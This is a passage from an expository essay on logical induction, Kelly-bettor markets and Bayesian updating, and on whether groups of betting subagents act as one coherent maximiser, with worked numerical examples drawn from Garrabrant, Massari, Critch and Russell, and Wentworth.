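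Continuity also lets the market handle paradoxical claims, such as "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells otherwise would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither. For a series of such claims, one for each day, the market's prices approach 50 cents.

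### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many properties from the criterion alone, mostly by describing a trader who would exploit any market that lacked them. For example, the price of every claim approaches a limit. If it kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40, a trader who never held more than one contract could buy low and sell high forever.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems end up at $1 and refuted claims at $0. If two claims can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. This sum rule holds even for claims the axioms leave undecided.

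Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each input n, the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but this may take millions of days. A trader could buy the claim for input n whenever it costs less than 95 cents on day n, holding at most one unproved contract at a time. The trader would make at least 5 cents from each proof. If such low prices kept recurring, the trader would exploit the market, so the price of the nth claim on day n must approach $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures after checking enough of them.

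If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using such prices when one program has to estimate what another will do before it can prove anything about the other program.

The price of a claim that the axioms can't refute never goes to zero. If it did, a trader could buy one contract when the price first fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, all for less than a dollar in total. There would always be a plausible world in which the claim was true and every contract was worth $1, so the trader's plausible net worth would have no upper limit. This would count as exploiting the market even if the trader never received a cent, because exploitation here means that nobody can rule out an enormous gain.

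### How the market differs from a Kelly market

| | Kelly market | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | Bettors with a probability for each outcome | Programs that turn prices into orders |
| Size of bets | Log utility determines it | Any size, within a budget |
| Starting weights | Shares of wealth | Weights on a list of programs and budgets |
| When gains count | When a contract settles | On any day, if they exist in at least one plausible world |
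| Price | Average belief, weighted by wealth | A price at which the firm gains almost nothing |
| Guarantee | Log loss close to the best trader's | No efficient trader with limited losses gains without limit |

The most important difference is that a trader in logical induction doesn't need a forecast. In prediction with expert advice, every expert makes one, but the trader who compares φ with "not not φ" only applies a small piece of logic to the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one reason the method works, because many traders that each apply one simple rule can together make prices satisfy complicated relationships.

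For the same reason, a trader's wealth is not necessarily a posterior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the evidence, but the trader in this example assigned no probabilities. Its profit measures how long other traders left a pricing mistake uncorrected. Even a trader with definite beliefs can stake just a dollar a day however rich it becomes, so that its wealth grows by addition rather than multiplication.

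The starting weights work somewhat like a prior. Across all its copies, the first trader on the list can lose at most 1 dollar, the second 50 cents and the tenth about 0.2 cents. The weights also limit how much each trader can gain, by the same argument that limits regret in a Kelly market. The firm never gains more than 1 dollar and the other copies together never lose more than 2 dollars, so a copy with weight v can gain at most 3/v dollars. *Logical Induction* uses this argument only to show that gains are finite, but the size of the limit also matters.

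Trader number 100, with a budget of 1 dollar, has a weight of 2^(−101), so it could gain up to about 8 × 10^30 dollars. If it makes one cent a day from a pricing mistake, the limit alone would allow the mistake to last for more than 10^32 days. The list of traders also includes Kelly bettors whose beliefs a program can compute quickly, as long as they limit their orders when prices are close to 0 or 1. A Kelly bettor with the same number and budget reinvests its gains, so its wealth grows much faster. If claims settle quickly, the same limit means the prices' total log loss can exceed the bettor's by at most about 71 nats.

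Other weights give lower limits. *A measure theoretic generalization of logical induction* proves that a version of the construction works with any weights for which the sum of weight times budget is finite. Weights of 2^(−b)/(k(k + 1)) meet this condition and keep the firm's maximum loss at 2 dollars. Trader number 100 could then gain at most about 61,000 dollars, and the limit for the Kelly bettor falls from 71 nats to 11.

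The traders need no utility function, but the market is more than a device for the proof, because any prices that meet the criterion are also the prices of some market that contains all the efficient traders and one other trader. An algorithm can still meet the criterion without simulating this market.

### Kelly bettors who learn only part of the outcome

A proof usually gives only partial information about which sentences are true. For example, a proof of "φ or ψ" rules out the case where both are false but leaves the other three possible. Kelly bettors can handle this if the exchange lists a contract for every combination of truth values. In the next example, bettors A and B each start with 60 dollars.

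| Combination | A's probability | B's probability | Price | Price after a proof of "φ or ψ" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.385 |
| Only φ true | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.308 |
| Only ψ true | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.308 |
| Neither true | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |

Before the proof, A buys 96 contracts on "both true", 60 on each of the next two combinations, and some on "neither true", which the proof makes worthless. At the new prices, A's contracts are worth about 73.85 dollars, or 61.5% of all the money. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. A gave "φ or ψ" a probability of 0.8 and the market gave it 0.65, so A's initial share of ½ becomes ½ × 0.8/0.65, or 0.615.

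To see why this always works, suppose that traders learn only that the true outcome is in some group E. Trader i holds w_i p_i(s)/m_s contracts on each outcome s. If p_i(E) and m(E) are the trader's and the market's total probabilities for the group, the price of each remaining outcome rises to m_s/m(E). The holdings are then worth

Σ_(s in E) (w_i p_i(s)/m_s) × (m_s/m(E)) = w_i p_i(E)/m(E)

The old price m_s cancels, leaving Bayes' rule for the event E. The new prices equal the average of the traders' updated beliefs, weighted by their new wealth. At these prices every trader already holds what Kelly's rule prescribes, so nobody needs to trade. The same argument covers a continuous range of outcomes, such as where a dart lands, with integrals in place of sums.

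In the last section's basketball example, wealth matched Bayes' rule less closely before the final result. That market had a contract only on who would win, so the forecasters couldn't bet on what would happen in each quarter. Wealth follows Bayes' rule exactly only if there are contracts on every outcome that traders might learn to distinguish.

That requirement is hard to meet in mathematics. Fifty unrelated claims have about 10^15 combinations of true and false, and each trader must assign coherent probabilities to all of them. The timing of a proof can also be informative, for example if true claims of some kind tend to have short proofs, but traders can't bet on timing when contracts depend only on whether claims are true. The result shows that Bayes' rule still holds when evidence is incomplete, but it assumes that traders know which combinations of outcomes are possible. Logical induction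 drops that assumption, and wealth then no longer exactly matches posterior probability.

### Why logical induction is impractical

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend their algorithm for practical use, and they call its running time "abysmal". Each day it may have to try an enormous number of price lists. For each list, it checks the firm's profit under every combination of true and false for the claims the firm trades. The researchers compare their method with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which averages over all computable hypotheses and can't be carried out exactly by any computer. Simplified versions of Solomonoff's idea are common in machine learning, and the researchers hope their algorithm can be simplified in a similar way. A market of faster, simpler traders would be easier to run but would miss more patterns.

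No logical inductor can come with a computable schedule for how fast its prices become accurate, so slow convergence is not just a fault of this algorithm. Suppose a program could compute, for any claim and any threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the claim's price would stay above that threshold if the claim were a theorem. Two computers could then decide whether any claim has a proof. One would search for a proof, while the other checked whether the price fell below a threshold after the corresponding day. If the claim has no proof, its price settles below $1, so the second computer would eventually find such a fall. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in general which claims have proofs, so the supposed program cannot exist.

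The method also has no way to concentrate on a question that someone cares about. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same criterion, lists this as a drawback, along with inefficient use of resources. It adds that logical inductors may give poor answers about what would follow if a theorem were false. Once the price of a claim reaches zero, probabilities conditional on that claim have no clear meaning. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals more directly with decisions. It sets a standard for agents who learn to choose well without knowing all logical truths, and shows that agents with limited computing power can meet it.

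### Criticism of the criterion

The prices that a logical inductor approaches would fail the criterion if someone posted them on the first day and never changed them. A trader with 1 dollar could work through a series of undecided claims, at each step moving all its money into a contract that combined its earlier picks with the cheaper answer to the next claim. The number of contracts it held would at least double with each step. No proof would ever rule out the combination, so the trader's wealth in some plausible world would grow without limit. In an actual logical inductor, the trader's own purchases stop the price of its combination from falling to zero. The failure of the fixed prices does not make the changing prices any less useful.

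In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) also object that logical induction ignores the relationship between a general claim and its instances, depends on a particular set of axioms, and is hard to extend beyond formal logic.

The first objection is partly right. If the axioms include the usual rules of logic, the limiting price of "some number has this property" is at least as high as the price of "7 has this property". But even if every number has the property, the price of "all numbers have it" may stay below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues accept this because no computable method can guarantee both that this price will approach $1 in such cases and that limiting prices will be coherent. The third objection also needs qualifying. The construction works for any statements that are true or false, including statements about the pixels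 of a webcam image, although Garrabrant and colleagues did not develop this application.

The second objection is harder to answer. The proof program determines which worlds remain plausible, so trading can't reduce confidence in the program's axioms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like trust in a set of axioms to depend on whether those axioms make money in the market.

One proposal is a market where each contract is a move in a game. The holder of a contract on "some number has this property" may exchange it for a contract that a number from a finite list of their choosing has it. With a contract on "all numbers have this property", the opponent chooses the list. For example, one conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. The opponent names some numbers, the holder names such a pair beyond each of them, and a computer checks the answer. This settles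 the bet even if nobody ever proves or refutes the conjecture.

Someone in this market may be certain that a number with some property exists but be unable to find it, and then the contract is worth little to them. The price is therefore no longer simply the probability that the claim is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh connect this to constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires a way to find it. They also prove that some compromise is unavoidable, because no computable payment rule can always approach $1 for true claims and $0 for false ones when the claims alternate between "for all" and "there exists" four or more times.

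## Does a system made of betting parts become coherent as a whole?

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of a hundred traders with fixed beliefs, and the price moved like a Bayesian statistician's forecast. They wrote that "a kind of collective Bayesianity" emerges from such a group. The strongest version of the claim is that these traders together form one Bayesian with log utility, and that nobody outside the group could tell its bets from a single person's.

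### Many bettors who bet like one

Suppose the group bets against an outside house that buys and sells a contract at price m. The members have W dollars between them, and trader i owns a share w_i. A Kelly bettor's purchase is proportional to wealth and to the gap between belief and price, so the group as a whole buys

Σ W w_i (p_i − m) / (m(1 − m)) = W (p̄ − m) / (m(1 − m)), where p̄ = Σ w_i p_i

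One Kelly bettor who owned all W dollars and believed p̄ would buy exactly this amount. If the event happens, trader i ends up with

W w_i p_i / m = (W p̄ / m) × (w_i p_i / p̄)

The first bracket is that single bettor's final wealth, and the second is trader i's share of it under Bayes' rule. Each member's bet therefore combines a share of the group's bet against the house with a bet with the other members at the price p̄. The bet with the other members produces the Bayesian update, although nobody places it deliberately.

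In the next table, the house offers even money on a coin. Trader E thinks heads has a 60% chance and trader F thinks it has a 10% chance. Each splits their money between heads and tails according to their beliefs. So does a single bettor who owns all the money and starts by treating E and F as equally likely to be right. The first toss lands heads.

| | Wealth | Belief in heads | On heads | On tails | Net bet |
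|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First toss, E | $100 | 0.60 | $60 | $40 | $20 on heads |
| First toss, F | $100 | 0.10 | $10 | $90 | $80 on tails |
| First toss, single bettor | $200 | 0.35 | $70 | $130 | $60 on tails |
| Second toss, E | $120 | 0.60 | $72 | $48 | $24 on heads |
| Second toss, F | $20 | 0.10 | $2 | $18 | $16 on tails |
| Second toss, single bettor | $140 | 0.529 | $74 | $66 | $8 on heads |

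E gave heads six times the probability that F did, so the single bettor now thinks the odds are 6 to 1 that E is right. E also has six times as much money as F. The single bettor puts 74 dollars on heads and 66 on tails, a net bet of 8 dollars on heads. The separate bets of E and F add up to the same net bet.

A group of bettors who care only about average wealth doesn't bet like one person with their combined money and average belief. On the first toss, E would stake 100 dollars on heads and F would stake 100 on tails, so their bets would cancel. A single bettor with their combined money and average belief would stake all 200 dollars on tails. Any group of Kelly bettors does bet like one person, and so does a group of such groups. The essay *Hierarchical Agency* calls for any theory of agents made of smaller agents to have the same kind of object at every level, and rejects theories in which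 agents vote and the result is a contract. Kelly groups meet this requirement as far as betting goes.

They also need a way to trade with each other for free. Suppose the house charges 51 cents for a contract on either side. On the first toss E buys 36 contracts on heads and F buys 156 on tails. Each pair of opposite contracts costs the group $1.02 and pays $1, so the group wastes 72 cents on the 36 pairs however the coin lands. If E and F can trade with each other first, F sells E contracts on heads for 49 cents, and the group buys only 112 contracts on tails from the house, the same number that one bettor with their combined money would buy.

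The group's beliefs are coherent because its members' beliefs already are, and an average of coherent probabilities is also coherent. Betting lets the members learn collectively. In logical induction, by contrast, traders create the coherence by profiting from inconsistent prices.

### Does it have to be log utility?

Traders with constant absolute risk aversion also bet as a group like one trader of the same kind. That trader's belief is the geometric average described in the section on other markets, and their risk tolerance is the sum of the members' tolerances. But settled bets don't change the weights in that average, so the combined trader never learns from the results. Log utility is special because the group both bets and updates like a single trader.

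In *Price Probabilities*, Massari uses a harder test of unity, asking whether prices fit together over time as one person's probabilities would. He takes the starting price of a claim on each whole sequence of outcomes, rather than just the next outcome as before, and divides it by the total price of all sequences of the same length. One person's probabilities are time-consistent, meaning that if the only outcomes are *a* and *b*, the probability of *aa* equals the probability of *aaa* plus that of *aab*. Massari proves that when traders disagree, the rescaled prices have this property only if all the traders have log utility.

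His example uses the two traders from before, one who puts the chance of *a* at 1/3 in every round and one who puts it at 2/3. They start with equal shares, don't discount the future and are almost indifferent to risk (γ close to 0). The price of a sequence is then the higher of the two probabilities they give it.

| Sequence | Price | Price after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| *aaa* | 8/27 | 1/5 |
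| *aab* | 4/27 | 1/10 |
| *aaa* and *aab* together | 12/27 | 3/10 |

Someone who adopts the last column as their beliefs and cares only about average profit would pay 1/3 of a dollar for a claim that pays a dollar if the first two outcomes are *aa*. They would also sell claims on *aaa* and *aab* for 3/10 of a dollar in total. An arbitrageur who takes the other side of both deals makes about 3 cents for certain. If *aa* doesn't occur, neither side owes anything. If it does, the arbitrageur owes a dollar after the second outcome but is sure to receive one after the third, and can borrow in the meantime.

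Nobody can carry out this arbitrage at the actual prices, because the claim on *aa* costs 4/9 and the claims on *aaa* and *aab* together cost 12/27, which is also 4/9. The gap appears only after rescaling, because the prices of all two-outcome sequences add up to 4/3 and those of all three-outcome sequences to 40/27. The arbitrage works only against someone who treats the rescaled numbers as beliefs and trades both at the start and later. Someone who knew there would be three rounds could avoid this by working backwards from the three-outcome figures in the last column and giving *aa* a probability of 3/10 from the start.

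Rescaling fails because interest rates depend on who is rich. A sure dollar one period later costs $1 after *aa* but $1.33 after *ab*, because after *ab* the traders are equally rich again and their disagreement affects the price. Dividing the prices for all histories of the same length by one number can't correct for both. With log utility, the problem doesn't arise because a sure dollar one period later costs the discount factor β after every history. The proof assumes that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so it doesn't cover constant absolute risk aversion.

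Forecasts can lose time consistency and still be accurate. With γ close to 0, the rescaled prices are the forecasts with the smallest worst-case regret for a known number of rounds, and Massari proves that for any γ their total log loss stays within a constant of the loss under Bayes' rule. A market without log utility can therefore have arbitrage-free prices and forecasts about as good as a Bayesian's, even though no single Bayesian holds the beliefs that the rescaled prices describe.

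### What does the group want?

So far every trader has wanted money, which gives the group one goal, but people usually want money to buy different things. Wentworth (2019) argues in *Why Subagents?* that a market is hard to exploit but does not, in general, have a utility function. The distribution of wealth acts as a hidden variable, so two markets with identical prices can make different choices if different people are rich.

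For Kelly bettors, this hidden variable is the Bayesian posterior, so for beliefs it represents what the group has learned. But it also changes the group's goals, which is stranger. If E spends money on music and F spends it on sport, one toss of heads leaves E with six sevenths of the group's money, so the toss makes the group prefer concerts to football.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that the members might agree to this odd behaviour in advance. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

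No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can give both of them 27. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is above 2/3, Alice gets it all. Between those values the robot always splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person. It could use the colour to decide, but the other person still can't expect more than 20.

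Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs. They prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, every action maximises

w_1 P_1 E_1 + w_2 P_2 E_2

Here P_i is the probability that person i's beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed, and E_i is the utility person i would now expect from the action. After each observation, the weights w_i P_i change in the same proportions as posterior probabilities. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. The robot would follow the same policy if Alice's starting weight were anywhere between 2/11 and 9/11.

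The shift resembles Bayes' rule, but *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) calls it "quite different in its meaning". The weights determine how much each person's wishes count, not who the robot thinks is right. The robot uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice, and likewise for Bob. If the two agree about the facts, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to a result by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group maximises a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities.

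By the theorem, the weights on people's utilities follow Bayes' rule whatever their risk aversion, but the division of money does so only under log utility. Suppose the robot divides money instead of cake, and both people have constant relative risk aversion γ. At the best division, an extra dollar is worth the same whoever gets it, so w_i P_i c_i^(−γ) is equal for both people, where c_i is the amount that person i receives. This makes c_i proportional to (w_i P_i)^(1/γ), the tempered posterior from Massari's economy, which matches the Bayesian posterior only when γ is 1, the case of log utility.

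Critch and Russell's proof treats Alice and Bob as one imaginary decision maker, who thinks a hidden coin toss has decided whose picture of the world is correct. This person cares only about Alice's utility if her picture is correct, and only about Bob's if his is. Formally, the group is therefore one coherent maximiser, though an unusual one, because evidence about cake changes whose utility it favours.

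Such agreements can leave both parties worse off. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to be red or green, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get by splitting it. The policy is best for them only according to their own beliefs. Alice also has an incentive to break the agreement once she sees a green cake.

### Coalition or single maximiser?

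Wentworth's 2019 essay describes groups whose members keep separate goals. One member of a committee likes pepperoni on a pizza, another likes mushrooms, and each can veto any change. The committee therefore won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It never trades in a circle, so nobody can drain its money that way. But no utility function describes its choices, because the function would have to give the two pizzas equal value, and then any small improvement to one would make the committee swap the other for it. In fact, the committee may still refuse, even if the improvement is something both members like. Wentworth shows that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee of this kind. He suggests that human behaviour may come from such a committee, and leaves choices under uncertainty as an open problem.

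Nate Soares later persuaded John Wentworth that the committee does waste something. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) recounts the dispute, and *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which Wentworth co-wrote, sets out the argument. In that paper's example, David rates mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3 (higher is better), while John rates them 2, 3 and 1. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

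Suppose that half the time they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy equally often, which is worth 2 on average to David and 1.5 to John. If both give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, which is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John. If the offer of pepperoni came three times as often as the offer of anchovy, David would lose from this deal. They could then draw lots when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability one third. Anchovy would be as common as before, pepperoni would replace mushroom, and both would gain 0.25 on average.

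The essay concludes that a group with vetoes has an incentive to keep signing such contracts until it acts as a single maximiser. It also challenges economists who believe that markets have no overall utility function to explain why they aren't rich, since if they are right, anyone who arranges the missing contracts could keep a share of the gains.

One answer is that contracts are hard to write and enforce. The essay lists other gaps. Bargaining can fail. Its traders ignore the future when they swap pizzas but think ahead when they sign the contract. Unless David and John expect the same offers, there may be no lottery that appeals to both. The essay suggests that bets might solve this last problem, and Critch and Russell's theorem describes the best contract of that kind. But that contract's weights change with the evidence, so even a perfect contract wouldn't give the group a fixed utility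 function over pizzas.

Contracts also depend on knowing what the others want. Suppose the robot weights Alice and Bob equally and they agree about the cake's colour. It should split the cake, for a total of 40. If Alice claims that a whole cake is worth 50 to her, the robot gives her all of it. Critch and Russell avoid this by assuming that everyone knows everyone's beliefs and utilities, and that each person has already learned all they want to from the other's opinion. Where people can hide their aims, they may do better with a procedure that is hard to cheat, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. The result is a coalition with rules rather than a single maximiser, and it gives up the gains from betting in exchange for safety. So the argument for merging is strong only where members can verify each other's aims and enforce a contract.

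### When an average is a bad compromise

Even completely honest members may object to how the group combines them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats each part of a system as a probability distribution describing both what the part expects and what it wants. An outcome is worth ln P_i to part i, where P_i is the probability the part assigns to that outcome. A part benefits from joining the group if this value is higher on average when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow the part's own.

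With the arithmetic average, which is also the price in a Kelly market, they prove that a merger can't benefit some parts without harming others. A short calculation shows why. If w_i is part i's weight, the weighted average of all the parts' gains is

−Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j D(P_i‖P_j)

Relative entropy is never negative, so if any two parts differ, the average gain is below zero and somebody loses.

A geometric average can do better if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose two parts both give the first outcome a probability of 90%. One part gives the second and third outcomes 8% and 2%, and the other gives them 2% and 8%. The geometric average, after rescaling, is about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. This raises the probability of the outcome both parts favour, and each part gains about 0.016. Under the arithmetic average of 90%, 5% and 5%, each loses about 0.042. With only two outcomes, Lee and colleagues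 prove that two parts with different distributions can't both gain from a geometric average either, and some larger sets of parts can't all gain, whatever the weights.

Kelly bettors can still benefit from trading, because they want money rather than a price that matches their opinion. Each expects their log wealth to grow by D(p_i‖m). The theorem applies when the distributions represent goals. In that case, the arithmetic average that lets the group learn like a Bayesian is a poor way to choose what the group should aim for.

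### Members who plan around the price

The composite bettor exists only if the members take prices as given. Traders may have reasons not to, especially if the group acts on its price. Traders A and B from the earlier examples have equal wealth and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, so the price is 60 cents. Suppose the group will build a bridge only if the price reaches 65 cents, and A wants the bridge. A can move the price to 65 cents by betting as though the probability were 0.9. By A's own belief, this lowers A's expected log wealth by about 0.08, which is equivalent to losing about 8% of A's money for certain. If the bridge is worth more than that to A, A will make the bet and the group will build the bridge.

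The group's bets remain coherent after this manipulation. To an outsider, the group would look like a single Bayesian who takes the 0.9 hypothesis seriously, so coherence is not evidence that the price reflects anyone's beliefs.

Many small traders can also act as one large trader. A's 60 dollars might belong to a hundred people with A's belief. Each of them has little effect on the price alone, but if they all agree to buy less, they can push the price down as A did in the earlier example, and all of them expect to do better. Such agreements are hard to sustain because each trader is tempted to break them and buy more at the low price, but traders who share an owner or a computer program don't face that temptation.

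### Questions that never settle

Money moves between traders only when bets settle. If A and B bet on a question that nobody ever answers, the price stays at 60 cents and neither gains influence. The prices may be coherent, but the group learns nothing about that question.

A market may even seem to learn when it doesn't. Suppose A and B start with equal wealth and bet on rain for ten days, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, and it rains on eight of them. A then has 97% of the money. They also disagree about an election, where A gives a candidate a 30% chance and B gives 70%. The price of the candidate's contract falls from 50 cents to 31 cents over the ten days, although the weather contained no information about the election.

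This is correct Bayesian reasoning from an odd prior, in which one of the two traders is right about everything. A more sensible prior would allow A to be right about the weather and B about politics. The traders can get the same effect by keeping a separate account for each topic, so that winnings from bets on rain don't affect the election price. But someone has to decide which topics belong together, and the market provides no evidence on questions that never settle.

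### Who sets the starting wealth?

A group of Kelly bettors needs starting shares of wealth, just as a Bayesian needs a prior. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the bettors make the best use of past evidence if the world behaves as though it had been drawn at random, with those starting shares as the probabilities. Real fortunes come from savings, inheritance and luck, so there is no reason to expect them to form a good prior.

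Evidence can make up for bad starting weights on beliefs, because the regret bound limits how much worse the price can forecast than the best trader, even if that trader starts with little wealth. Evidence doesn't correct the weights on goals in this way. If Alice and Bob agree about the facts, no observation changes their weights, so someone who starts with nine tenths of the influence keeps it. Critch and Russell leave the choice of starting weights to bargaining. If Alice and Bob disagree about the facts, influence moves to whoever forecasts better, whatever that person's goals are.
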